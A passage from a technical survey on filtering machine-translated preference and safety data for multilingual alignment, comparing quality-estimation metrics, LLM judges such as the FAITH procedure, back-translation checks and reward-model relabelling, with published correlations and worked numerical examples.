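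In tests with references, removing those examples lowered the average correlation from 0.583 to 0.470 for Claude 3.7, from 0.544 to 0.468 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 0.513 to 0.325 for the largest Llama 4 model tested. Li and colleagues did not report this comparison for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer who prompts a language model with instructions alone can therefore expect lower correlations than those in the table. Asking the models to mark errors before giving a score also lowered the correlation, slightly for Claude 3.7 (0.583 to 0.577) and sharply for GPT-4o (0.506 to 0.335).

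Five examples are easy to obtain, though they require a native speaker. But the trained metric is much faster than a large language model. SSA-COMET rated the whole test set for a language pair in under two minutes, and that speed matters for a dataset with hundreds of thousands of texts.

Published correlations are often for metrics that use reference translations, so they can be misleading for a filter, which has no references. In Wolof, MetricX-24 reached a correlation of 0.560 with a reference, nearly double its 0.291 without one. In Amharic, the reference added only 0.04. One explanation is that a metric that handles Wolof poorly can still detect shared words in two Wolof texts, but can't match Wolof to French. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation fell by only 0.02 on average without references.

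### What changed for Twi

AfriCOMET's correlation of 0.060 in Twi is now out of date. With the newer encoder, AfriCOMET v1.1 reaches 0.561 without any Twi ratings, and SSA-COMET-MTL reaches 0.659 with nearly 5,000 of them.

Some of the improvement probably comes from the test set, though. Li and colleagues also ran the newer metrics on AfriMTE, an older set of human ratings created alongside the original AfriCOMET. On that set, their Spearman correlations in Twi were only 0.209 (AfriCOMET v1.1) and 0.194 (SSA-COMET-MTL), even with reference translations. AfriMTE has only 100 to 200 translations per language pair, from Wikipedia text, so its figures are imprecise. It also uses a single translation system for each pair. On a test set with six systems of very different quality, a metric can do well by telling the good systems from the bad ones.

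A developer who translates a whole dataset with one system needs to rank that system's own output, which is closer to the older test. Suppose a metric has a correlation $\rho$ with human ratings across many systems, and the quality of one system's output has a standard deviation only $u$ times as large. If the metric's errors stay the same size, the correlation on that output is roughly

$$\rho' = \frac{u\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+u^2\rho^2}}$$

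For $\rho = 0.66$ and $u = 0.5$, this gives 0.40. The figures in the table above are therefore better for comparing metrics than for predicting how well a filter will work.

In the older test, AfriCOMET v1.1 had a correlation of 0.566 for Yoruba to English and 0.473 for English to Yoruba. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the difference is consistent with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that support for the target language matters more. Translating English preference data requires the harder direction, from English.

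### Indian languages

*How Good is Zero-Shot MT Evaluation for Low Resource Indian Languages?* (2024) tested metrics on translations from English into Assamese, Kannada, Maithili and Punjabi. The better of two COMET versions tuned for Indian languages averaged 0.28 and 0.38 on two measures of correlation with human ratings. It did best in Kannada (0.35 and 0.51) and worst in Maithili (0.22 and 0.30). Maithili, unlike Kannada, is related to Hindi, so being related to a major language doesn't ensure good results. COMET normally uses a reference translation, so QE, which works without one, might well do worse.

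Developers can compare metrics on *IndicQE-APE* (2026), a benchmark for QE in Indian languages. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) describes a learned metric for these languages.

In WMT's 2025 evaluation, some systems translating into Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, produced a mixture of languages instead. CometKiwi detected catastrophic translations into Bhojpuri with an F1 of 58%, compared with 78% for a second human rater and 18% for a baseline that used only the source. CometKiwi was therefore useful for removing the worst output, at least with the best possible threshold. Polyic-3, another metric in the evaluation, did better than CometKiwi in Bhojpuri (67%) but much worse in Serbian (33% against CometKiwi's 55%).

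*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) studies translated safety prompts, which are closer to alignment data. Native speakers rated 315 translations in each of three languages. The Spearman correlation between their ratings and CometKiwi's scores was 0.285 in Bengali, 0.270 in Thai and 0.096 in Chinese. xCOMET-XL's scores correlated slightly better with the ratings in all three languages (0.358, 0.284 and 0.178).

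Chinese has by far the most text of the three, so resources alone can't explain this order. Perhaps nearly all the Chinese translations were good, which would leave only small quality differences for a metric to rank. If so, a low correlation would do less harm for Chinese than for a language with many bad translations.

The same study reports, as some reassurance, that the automatic metrics' scores agreed about as well in Swahili and Javanese as they did in Bengali. This agreement is weak evidence that the scores were right, because COMET and CometKiwi were trained on the same ratings and can easily make the same mistakes.

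### Maasai and the African results at WMT

WMT's 2025 evaluation included two language pairs without references, English to Maasai and English to Italian. Averaged over the two, CometKiwi's rate of agreement with human raters on individual texts was 0.485, compared with 0.492 for a control metric that used only the translation and 0.514 for the reference-free MetricX-25. These averages combine Maasai, an East African language, with Italian, one of the best-resourced languages in Europe, so they may hide a large difference between the two pairs.

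Human annotators often marked an entire Maasai translation as an error, frequently because the system had invented the text. In Italian, most errors were short and isolated. A filter would therefore have to find the usable translations among many useless ones in Maasai, but a few errors in mostly good text in Italian.

WMT also tested metrics on an African test set from Li and colleagues' project, which has 11 language pairs. For most pairs, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.4, and for Portuguese to Emakhuwa it was around 0.1. MetricX-25 was the strongest of the trained entries, but it did only about as well as chrF, which needs a reference translation and so can't serve as a filter. A large gain in Japanese to Chinese had led Juraska and colleagues to expect that MetricX-25's new encoder would handle many more languages better than the old one, but the African results give little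 sign that it solved the problem for those languages.

### Three ways for a filter to go wrong

A simple model separates the possible failures. Let $q$ be the quality that a careful human rater would assign to a translation into language $L$, and $s$ the metric's score:

$$s = a_L + b_L\,q + \varepsilon$$

The offset $a_L$ moves all scores in the language up or down. The slope $b_L$ sets how much the score changes with quality, and $\varepsilon$ is the metric's random error.

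If the error in quality estimation scores is much larger than the effect of translation quality on them, the scores don't rank translations by quality. A filter that uses these scores then discards data almost at random, whatever threshold it uses.

If only the offset is wrong, every score shifts by the same amount and the ranking stays intact. A threshold that suits other languages then keeps far too few pairs or far too many. Spearman correlation doesn't reveal this because it depends only on the ranking.

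If the slope and the error are both small, the scores rank translations correctly but are bunched together, much as CometKiwi's were for wrong numbers in the Greek test. A slightly different threshold then changes the result completely, and other influences on the score, such as length, can outweigh quality.

Bunched scores can also be a sign that a model ranks translations poorly. If a model's squared error is as low as its information allows, the standard deviation of its scores equals the standard deviation of the human ratings times the Pearson correlation between the two. For example, if the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the correlation is 0.3, the scores have a standard deviation of only 0.06. Stretching the scores to a wider scale would not add information.

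### The same threshold in four languages

Suppose a developer translates 10,000 preference pairs into each of four languages, equally well. In each language, 1,000 pairs have a badly translated chosen response. The developer uses the chosen-only rule with a threshold of 0.75 everywhere. The scores are invented and follow normal distributions:

| Language | Average score, sound | Average score, bad | Standard deviation | Sound pairs kept | Bad pairs kept |
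|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, well calibrated | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 7,900 | 200 |
| B, shifted | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 600 | 0 |
| C, bunched | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 8,940 | 690 |
| D, no ranking | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 7,900 | 880 |

The filter keeps 81% of the pairs in language A and 6% in language B, although the translations are equally good and the metric ranks them equally well in both languages. If the developer trained one model on both languages, B would supply only 7% of the pairs. The pairs kept in B would be very clean, so checking the kept pairs would not expose the problem.

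Lowering B's threshold to 0.59 or raising C's to about 0.777 gives the same result as in A. However, setting C's threshold 0.02 too high leaves only 56% of its sound pairs, compared with 80% after the same mistake in A. In D, the filter achieves nothing even though its 88% retention rate looks healthy, since 10% of the remaining pairs are still bad.

### Choosing a metric and threshold for each language

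Ibrahim and colleagues recommend choosing the metric and the threshold separately for each translation direction. No system was best in every direction. ReMedy, a metric trained on human preferences between translations, gave the highest average score in 39.5% of directions, Qwen3-4B in 29.0% and MetricX-24 in 21.3%. Averaged over all directions, MetricX-24 gave professional translations 0.62, while CometKiwi-XL gave them only 0.33. A CometKiwi threshold chosen on European languages would be unusable in many other languages.

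But choosing the metric with the highest scores is risky, because the test contained only good translations. A metric that gave every text a score of 1 would score highest in every direction and be useless as a filter. The study's result on combining metrics has the same weakness. The average of all nine systems scored 0.463, well below the best one, and Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that averaging dilutes the stronger signals. But 0.463 is just the mean of the nine individual results, so the test can't show whether a combination would be better at separating good translations from bad.

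The low scores are more informative. In 18.3% of translation directions, even the system that gave the highest scores rated professional translations below 0.5 on average. Ibrahim and colleagues advise using automatic filtering cautiously in these directions.

Professional translations are still useful for setting thresholds. A developer could score the FLORES-200 translations from English into the target language and set the threshold so that, for example, 90% of them pass. This corrects for a shifted score scale without new annotation. Unlike a percentile rule, it also lets the retention rate fall where the machine translations are actually worse. The threshold may still need adjusting for preference data, since FLORES-200 consists of single sentences and most responses are longer.

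A developer could test whether the metric ranks translations at all by pairing each English sentence with the translation of a different sentence. If these mismatched pairs score about as high as the correct ones, the metric is useless in that language. Deleting a clause from each translation would be a harder test. Neither test needs a native speaker, but passing them shows only that the metric detects gross errors.

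Sentence embeddings may be a fallback for catching unrelated text where QE fails. Ibrahim and colleagues tested four embedding models on finding the correct translation of a sentence among all the sentences in a test set, in 6,654 translation directions. They scored each model by averaging 1 divided by the rank of the correct translation, so a model that always ranked it first would score 1. Microsoft's Harrier had the highest average, 0.963, but it was the best of the four in only 3,047 directions, so here too a developer would have to check the target language separately.

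## Filtering with a language model as judge

Where QE metrics work poorly, a developer can ask a general language model to rate the translations. The developer can instruct an LLM judge in ordinary words, without first collecting human ratings and training a metric. Paul and colleagues used such a judge to filter English preference data they had translated into Hindi.

### The FAITH procedure for Hindi

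They translated the data twice, once with Google Cloud Translation and once with Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta. They told Llama to leave code, web addresses, tables and mathematical symbols as they were. The judge was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, NVIDIA's version of a smaller Llama model. It received an English text with its Hindi translation and returned five scores from 1 to 5:

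- Fluency: is the Hindi natural and grammatical?
- Accuracy: does it keep the meaning?
- Idiomaticity: would a native speaker phrase it this way?
- Terminology: are specialised terms right?
- Handling of format: are punctuation, capitals and untranslatable elements intact?

The initials of the five categories spell FAITH. A text passes only with a 5 in every category. This rule is strict because a translation whose meaning is "mostly preserved with minor issues" gets a 4 for accuracy and fails. A preference pair contains three texts, so it needs fifteen 5s if the judge rates each text separately. If a sound translation had a 95% chance of a 5 in each category, and the scores were independent, only 46% of sound pairs would pass ($0.95^{15}$). Scores for the same text tend to rise and fall together, so the real loss should be smaller.

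Paul and colleagues also prompt the judge to give 0 where a category doesn't apply. For example, advice on boiling an egg contains no specialised terms, so its terminology score should be 0. They don't say whether a 0 counts as a failure. If it did, the filter would keep only texts with technical vocabulary, so anyone who copies the procedure should let zeros pass.

Together with a second test, this filter cut the 200,000 pairs translated by Llama to 100,000, and the 200,000 translated by Google to 80,000. Models trained on the filtered data did about as well as models trained on all of it. More of Llama's pairs may have passed because its translations were better. It translated each prompt or response as a whole, whereas Google's system often works line by line. But the judge is also a Llama model, and it may have favored Llama's translations because language models tend to overrate text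 from their own family.

### The second test and rejected responses

In the second test, the judge reads the Hindi prompt and a Hindi response without the English. It scores the response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, where a 5 for verbosity means the length is right. The test checks whether the prompt and response still fit together after translation. It could catch the mistranslation of "runny" as "firm" in the egg prompt, because six minutes is then the wrong answer.

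This test is a problem for rejected responses, which are supposed to be worse. Paul and colleagues give no passing score and don't say whether they applied the test to rejected responses. If they required full marks for both responses, the egg pair would fail even when translated perfectly, because twelve minutes is wrong and should score badly for correctness. The filter would keep only pairs in which the judge found nothing wrong with either answer, and these are the close pairs that translation flips most easily.

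A developer could avoid this by applying the second test only to the chosen response, or by using the difference between the two scores. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese models, describes a rule that uses the difference. A judge scored several responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. For safety data, the best score had to exceed 3 and the gap had to be at least 1. The responses came from the team's own models, not from translation, but the rule would transfer easily. It checks whether one response is still better than the other, which is what the label records.

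Safety pairs need separate treatment whichever rule the developer picks. When a prompt asks for something harmful, the chosen response is usually a refusal and the rejected one complies. A judge that rates helpfulness may well give the refusal a 1 and the harmful answer a 5. The judge prompt that Paul and colleagues used has no instruction for such pairs.

The first test has a related problem with clumsy English. Take the pair in which the rejected response is "It rain since Monday". A translation that keeps the mistake deserves a 5 for accuracy and perhaps a 2 for fluency, so it fails. A translation that repairs the mistake gets a 5 for fluency, and a judge could easily overlook the repair. The filter would then drop the pair that keeps the mistake and keep the one that has lost the contrast between its responses. But the five scores are separate, so a developer can require accuracy and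 correct format from rejected responses and ignore their fluency, which a single QE score doesn't allow.

### What a judge can take into account

An LLM judge can evaluate the prompt and both responses together. It could detect that the prompt uses "bate" for a baseball bat while the chosen response uses "murciélago", the word for the animal. A metric that scores each text separately can't detect this mismatch. The judge can also compare the two translated responses and flag them if translation has made them identical.

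Another advantage of the judge is that a developer can give it rules about format, for example that `print` must stay in English, that a German decimal needs a comma, or that a prompt about capital letters makes no sense in Hindi. CometKiwi has no input for such rules, so its scores in these cases depend on what its training data contained.

The developer can also ask the judge whether the preference label still holds after translation. For example, the prompt could include the English pair, explain why the chosen response was better, and ask whether that reason still applies in Hindi. However, a model that is given the expected answer may simply agree with it. It also helps to have the judge give reasons for its verdicts. If it writes that a number changed in the second sentence, a person can check that in seconds, even with little knowledge of the language.

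FAITH uses few of these abilities. Its first test covers one text at a time, its second covers one response at a time, and both prompts forbid explanations. As published, the procedure is more like a QE metric with five outputs than a check on the whole pair.

The best available figure for how many bad items a full-marks rule catches comes from outside translation. *DKL* (2026) describes a filter for question-and-answer pairs about books that used Llama 3.1 70B as judge and dropped every pair scoring below 10 out of 10. It removed about 71% of the pairs that people had called ill-formed, and about 31% of all pairs in the two datasets. If one pair in ten was ill-formed, it also dropped about 26% of the good ones. This filter did somewhat better than the invented QE filter in the earlier worked example. By the same calculation, though, it would leave less useful data than no filter if the only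 damage were random label flips.

### Computing, prompts and refusals

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. A judge with 70 billion parameters therefore needs more than 100 times as much computing per token as the 2022 CometKiwi, which has about 550 million. The gap is smaller for a smaller judge or the largest CometKiwi. The judge also has to read instructions, which are often longer than the text it rates. If it rates the translation of the prompt and of both responses, and also rates how well each response fits the prompt, each pair takes five calls, and 200,000 pairs take a million.

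Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt, and the same change can push two judges in opposite directions. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, collected over a million scores from four open models in 27 languages, using nine prompt styles. When they wrote the instructions in the language of the text instead of English, the average score from Google's Gemma 3 rose by 0.83 on a scale of 1 to 5. The average from Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from Cohere, fell by 0.32, and in Yoruba it fell by 2.16. Native speakers had checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so poor translations may explain part of these changes. Whatever the cause, a filter that requires a score of 5 would keep very different data after such a change.

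The same experiment casts doubt on requiring full marks. Most of the texts were human-written references, which ought to score near the top. The four judges' average scores for translations and summaries together ranged from 4.02 to 4.42. The highest average had a standard deviation of 0.61. If that is the spread of individual scores, that judge must have scored at least 47% of the texts below 5, because a smaller share could not produce both figures. Some of the low scores were for summaries, which the judges rated more harshly. Still, before adopting a full-marks rule, a developer should run the judge on a few hundred professional translations and count how many it rejects.

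Judges may also refuse to score harmful text. Paul and colleagues found that language models often decline to translate it, so they used a safety classifier to find unsafe items, about 5% of their data, and sent those to Google instead. They don't report refusals by the judge, but a model that won't translate a request for bomb-making instructions might not rate the translation either. A script that treats a missing score as a failure would then delete the pairs that teach refusal. QE metrics don't have this problem because they only output numbers.

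### Agreement between languages

A reliable judge should give the same verdict on the same content in any language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this with five models on parallel data in 25 languages. The tasks were question answering, mathematics, translation, summarisation and dialogue. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, treating each language as a separate rater:

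$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is how often the judge gives the same verdict on an item in two languages picked at random. $\bar P_e$ is how often the verdicts would match by chance, given how common each verdict is overall. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Fu and Liu summarise their results as an average kappa of about 0.3. The values in their main results table average lower, at 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Agreement was worst in low-resource languages. On mathematics questions, one judge's verdicts in Telugu agreed with its verdicts in English barely more often than expected by chance.

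These low kappa values are partly a product of the test. Fu and Liu used only correct reference answers, because wrong answers that match across languages are hard to get. A good judge therefore marks nearly every answer "correct", which makes chance agreement very high. When verdicts match 90% of the time, kappa is 0.80 if half of all verdicts are "correct" (chance agreement of 50%), but only 0.11 if 94% are "correct" (chance agreement of about 89%). Mehrabi and colleagues give the same warning about their own data, in which kappa fell towards zero although the raw verdicts mostly agreed.

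Reversing the formula recovers the raw agreement. The table does this for yes-or-no verdicts on reference translations in eight languages, the task closest to filtering:

| Judge | Correct translations accepted | Fleiss' kappa | Raw agreement (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94.2% | 0.133 | 90% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 92.6% | 0.131 | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.4% | 0.078 | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 0.169 | 80% |
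| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.6% | 0.146 | 58% |

Llama has the second-highest kappa but is by far the worst filter, because it would discard almost half of the correct translations. The judge in the FAITH procedure comes from the same model family. It had a different prompt and training, so the figure may not apply to it, but it suggests that many of the Hindi pairs FAITH removed could have been correctly translated.

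Some of the findings are useful for writing a judge prompt. Yes-or-no verdicts were generally more consistent than grades. Asking GPT-4o for an explanation raised its kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 on question answering, but only from 0.11 to 0.13 on translation. More detailed grading rules didn't reliably help. Fu and Liu also recommend a majority vote among three open models. The vote usually beat the worst of the three, but it beat the best of them in only two of ten comparisons, so it is mainly useful when a developer doesn't know which judge is best.

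### Newer judges and missing checks

*When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) removed the main weakness of that test by pairing each question with a right or wrong answer at random. GPT-4.1 was correct 82.8% of the time on a test of everyday cause and effect and 94.6% on a test of story endings. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 85.5% and 92.5%. The kappas were still only 0.18 to 0.44.

Those kappas are hard to reconcile with the accuracies. If a judge is right 94.6% of the time, its verdicts in two languages can differ on at most about 11% of items. If right and wrong answers were equally common, kappa would then be at least 0.78, but the reported value is 0.29. Fu and Lu may have calculated kappa from whether each verdict was right, in which case high accuracy would lower it. Either way, the accuracy figures are a better guide to how well these judges would filter.

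The proposed remedy uses the judge's disagreements across languages. The judge translates an item into several languages, gives a verdict and a reason in each, then reads the conflicting reasons and decides again, for up to three rounds. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 82.8% to 85.4% and from 94.6% to 96.9%. With four languages and three rounds, one item can require a dozen verdicts in addition to the translations. That is too much computation for a whole dataset but may be practical for doubtful pairs.

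Results on preference pairs are more encouraging. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, measured how often judges picked the chosen response in RewardBench and in its translated version, M-RewardBench. GPT-4o did so 86.0% of the time in English and 85.8% on average in the other languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 88.8% to 88.1%, and the small open model Qwen3-8B from 88.8% to 86.1%. Most of these languages have plenty of text, so the averages are weak evidence of how well judges would do in Twi or Maasai.

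All of these judges are at least a year old. In the 2026 WMT results, Gemini 3.6 Flash was far better at rating translations than the 2022 CometKiwi, and GPT-5 judged preference pairs about images almost as well in Kazakh as in English. The low agreement that Fu and Liu found in 2025 probably understates what current models can do, at least in languages with a fair amount of text.

Researchers often don't check whether an LLM judge is reliable in the language they are working with. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings...* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges outside English or in several languages. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with people or known labels in at least one language, but that language was sometimes English, where the check is least needed. In one case, the researchers used the judge to rate dialogues in five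 languages but tested it only on English. Eight papers had no such comparison, and three of those covered low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. Fifteen of the 33 relied on a single family of models.

The review also cites a study of GPT-4 in nine languages, which found that the model tended to give high scores where people disagreed, most of all in lower-resource languages. A filter with this bias keeps bad translations. QE metrics tend to score good translations too low in such languages. GPT-4's bias is harder to notice, because a high retention rate looks like a sign that the translations are good.

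### A preference for machine wording

One reason to filter is to remove translationese, which language models may be poor at recognising. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) contains 600 film and television subtitles that OPUS-MT, an older translation system, translated into unnatural Swedish. For example, the system translated "Poor little thing" word for word as "Stackars lilla sak", although "sak" in Swedish refers only to objects. A native speaker wrote a more natural version of each subtitle.

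The team then tested 16 small models, with 270 million to 12 billion parameters, to see which version each gave a higher probability per token. Given only the Swedish, the models gave the human version the higher probability in 46% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. Adding the English sentence lowered this to between 32% and 49%, apparently because it makes wording that follows the English closely more probable. Adding earlier lines of dialogue raised the share, but seldom enough to reverse the preference.

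The models' preferences depended heavily on the type of error. When the machine version left words out, the best model from each of three families preferred it in only 19% to 32% of cases. When the machine version was overly literal, these models preferred it in 37% to 45% of cases without seeing the English, and in 54% to 71% when given the English and ten earlier lines.

These are probabilities from small models, and a large model asked about idiomatic Swedish may do better, but some evidence suggests that large judges share the bias. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between a human text and a version of it that had been through machine translation, in 30 languages. They showed each pair in both orders and counted only consistent choices. GPT-4o picked the machine version more often in languages with less text. A biased judge may still usually prefer the human text. One that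 they fine-tuned in the ordinary way chose the machine version in about 25% of its consistent verdicts.

The main effect on filtering is that literal translations will pass and some natural ones may fail. This should rarely change which response is better, since the same system translated both, but it weakens the case for using a judge to improve a model's style. FAITH may be especially prone to this problem, because its judge rates fluency and idiomaticity with the English in the prompt. A developer could use two prompts, one with the English to rate accuracy and format, and one without it to rate fluency. The Swedish results suggest that this would help, but they don't come from a prompted judge.

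### Choosing between a judge and QE

| | QE metric | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.55 to 10.7 billion parameters for CometKiwi | 70 billion in FAITH |
| Input | Usually one text and its source, about 512 tokens | Prompt and both responses together |
| Low-resource languages | Often scores good translations too low | May score bad translations too high |
| Main source of instability | Language and length of the text | Language and wording of the prompt |
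| Harmful text | Always gives a score | May refuse |
| Lost contrast after an accurate translation | Can't detect it | Can, if it sees both responses |

Neither a language model judge nor a trained metric is best in every language. On African languages, Gemini 2.5 Pro with five rated examples did about as well as a metric trained on African ratings. The open judges that Mehrabi and colleagues tested correlated with human ratings from the same project at only 0.22 to 0.46, even though the printed prompts include a reference translation. A developer with a weak open judge may therefore be better off with a trained metric, if one exists for the language.

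A judge could help most with errors in numbers and dates, since altering them hardly changes CometKiwi's score. None of these studies measures how often a judge detects such errors, and a script that compares digits uses less compute than either a judge or CometKiwi.

Applying simple rules and then QE is the combination with the clearest record. Vajda and colleagues used it to choose between competing Slovene translations, though not to filter alignment data. Applying the rules first reduces computation and catches errors that the metric handles badly.

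Adding a judge after QE is a reasonable next step, though the case for it here rests on arithmetic and not on an experiment. In the earlier worked example, QE flagged 3,300 of 10,000 pairs, of which 600 were corrupted and 2,700 sound. Suppose a judge reads only those pairs, confirms 80% of the corrupted ones and wrongly condemns 10% of the sound ones. Using the earlier formula for random flips, the options compare as follows:

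| Filter | Pairs kept | Corrupted among them | Worth in clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10% | 6,400 |
| QE alone | 6,700 | 6% | about 5,200 |
| QE, then judge | 9,250 | 5.6% | about 7,300 |
| Judge alone | 8,300 | 2.4% | about 7,500 |

The judge keeps most of the sound pairs that QE would have discarded, and it reads only a third of the data. The gain is smaller if the judge and the metric make the same mistakes, for instance if both penalise clumsy rejected responses. The 400 corrupted pairs that QE never flagged stay in the data. Many of them would be accurate translations that erased the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses, and the judge would have had to read every pair to find them.

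## Checking whether the preference label survived translation

A developer can check whether the label still holds by repeating the original judgement on the translated text instead of rating the translation. NVIDIA did this for safety data, in which each text is labelled safe or unsafe.

### The CultureGuard filter

Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, built training data for guard models, which detect harmful prompts and responses. They started from an English safety dataset and ended with 386,661 samples in English and eight other languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. Their procedure has five steps:

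1. One language model picks out the texts that are specific to a culture. Another rewrites these in English for each target culture, changing details such as names, food and festivals.
2. A jury of models labels each rewritten text as safe or unsafe. The text stays only if the majority vote matches the original label.
3. Google Translate translates the texts into the eight languages.
4. The pipeline translates each text back into English. A safety classifier labels the original English and the returned English, and the sample stays only if the two labels match.
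5. A judge rates the translation on the FAITH criteria, with a threshold of 3.5 out of 5.

The last threshold is far looser than the maximum score that Paul and colleagues required for Hindi. Joshi and colleagues chose it to discard few samples, because they consider a changed safety label a more serious error than a small change of meaning. This is their hypothesis, but it makes sense because a guard model learns from a text and its label and doesn't need the English source. If "What steps should I take to rob a house?" becomes a Hindi question about robbing a shop, it is still a correct example of an unsafe prompt, but if it becomes a question about preventing robberies, the label is wrong.

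The same reasoning applies to preference pairs. If a translation changes the rejected answer in the egg example from twelve minutes to thirteen, the preference label is still correct.

Translating the text back into English lets the classifier work in the language of its training data. The classifier needs this step because its average F1 for detecting harmful text was only 63.9% on the team's test prompts in all nine languages.

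### What back-translation hides

Back-translation can introduce an error that wasn't in the translation. If the Spanish warning about honey is correct but the system drops the "no" when translating it back, the filter discards a good sample. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

They don't discuss the opposite case, in which back-translation hides an error by undoing it. If the Spanish translation of "Keep the bat somewhere dry" wrongly uses "murciélago", the animal, for a baseball bat, the back-translation still matches the original exactly because English has one word for both, even though the Spanish reader gets advice about an animal.

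A label with only two values can hide translation errors, since a translation can change a text's meaning completely and keep its label by chance. *R3S* (2026) describes a similar check for maths, which accepts a translated problem if a model reasoning in English still solves it. Wrong translations seldom passed, because a mistranslated problem rarely has the same answer as the original. The check more often rejected correct translations, and limiting it to problems that the model could already solve in English reduced these mistakes. Developers checking preference labels could likewise first test whether the model agrees with the label on the English text.

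### Extending back-translation to preference pairs

Joshi and colleagues checked safety labels, so using their filter on preference pairs would be an extension of their work. The developer would translate the prompt and both responses back into English and replace the safety classifier with an English reward model $r$. With a prime for the returned texts, the reward gaps before and after are

$$g = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad g' = r(x',y'_w) - r(x',y'_l)$$

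If $g$ is clearly positive and $g'$ is near zero or negative, translation has probably erased or reversed the difference in quality between the two responses. If $g$ is negative, the reward model disagreed with the label before any translation, so $g'$ is little help in judging whether the label survived.

The table applies this check to the earlier examples, assuming a good reward model and an otherwise accurate back-translation:

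| Damage | What returns in English | Does the gap reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The honey advice loses its "no" | "Give honey before the first birthday" | Yes |
| "Runny" becomes "firm" in the prompt | A question about a firm yolk | Yes |
| The translator repairs "It rain since Monday" | Two identical sentences | Yes |
| The baseball bat becomes an animal | "Keep the bat somewhere dry" | No |
| A rhyme for "moon" becomes "pronto" | "Soon", which rhymes again | No |
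| The new readers don't drink wine | The original recommendation | No |

The third row shows an advantage over QE, but the same sensitivity can cause false alarms. If the German reproduces the grammatical mistake and the system corrects it when translating back, the contrast seems lost even though the German preserves it.

A related experiment gives reason for caution. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write responses in Spanish, Russian, German and French, then compared ways of ranking them. For one ranking, the model translated the responses into English and scored them with the reward implied by its own DPO training. On 100 pairs per language, this ranking matched GPT-4o's preference only 46% to 48% of the time, no better than chance. Scoring the untranslated responses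 against the English prompt raised agreement to 61% to 69%.

Yang and colleagues suspect that translation distorted the responses. However, a small model translated them, and a DPO reward depends on the probability of the exact wording, so a stronger translator and a separate reward model might do much better.

### Relabelling with a reward model

A multilingual reward model can also score the translated pair directly, without back-translation. The filter drops the pair if the rejected response gets the higher reward. How well this works depends on how often the model ranks the better response higher in that language.

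Gureja and colleagues measured this on M-RewardBench in 2024, for reward models that output a score and for general language models prompted to choose:

| Model | Average accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 83.5% | 81.9% (Persian) | 85.2% (French) |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 64.0% (Hebrew) | 79.8% (Spanish) |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | 70.5% | 60.5% (Greek) | 75.5% (Portuguese) |
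| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | 66.9% | 56.3% (Hindi) | 75.2% (Portuguese) |

Prompted models scored about 3% lower on average than in English, and the trained reward models scored more than 8% lower. Some of these models did worst in Hindi and Hebrew, which are far from the hardest cases.

Newer models do much better. *CroCo* reports an average of 88.2% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, whose preference data were entirely English, and 90.8% for the prompted model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A third model, Magistral-Small-2509, reached only 78.9%, so not every recent model does well. Skywork averaged 90.7% on the six Western European languages with separate results, which means it averaged about 87% on the others and could still do poorly on one of them.

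*RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on languages with little text. The researchers translated three English preference datasets into Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, four languages of India, and corrected the translations by hand. Two open reward models then chose between the responses. Accuracy averaged 52.7% over the 24 combinations of model, dataset and language, and ranged from 43.8% to 62.5%. In one example, a user asks how to hotwire a car. The reward model scored the safe response above the unsafe one in English and Hindi, but below it in Bodo (−3.64 against −2.45). Some labels are noisy even in English, which limits the possible accuracy, but that can't explain results this close to chance on safety data.

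### When relabelling does more harm than good

In the earlier example, 10% of the 10,000 translated pairs have flipped labels. If the reward model prefers the better response with probability $a$ in every pair, the filter drops a fraction $a$ of the flipped pairs and $1-a$ of the correctly labeled ones. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for random flips, under which the unfiltered data is equivalent to 6,400 clean pairs.

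| Accuracy $a$ | Source of the figure | Flipped pairs dropped | Sound pairs dropped | Worth in clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90.8% | Qwen3.6, average | 908 | 828 | about 7,900 |
| 88.2% | Skywork V2, average | 882 | 1,062 | about 7,600 |
| 64.0% | URM, Hebrew | 640 | 3,240 | about 4,800 |
| 54.3% | Llama-based reward model, Bodo safety data | 543 | 4,113 | about 3,700 |

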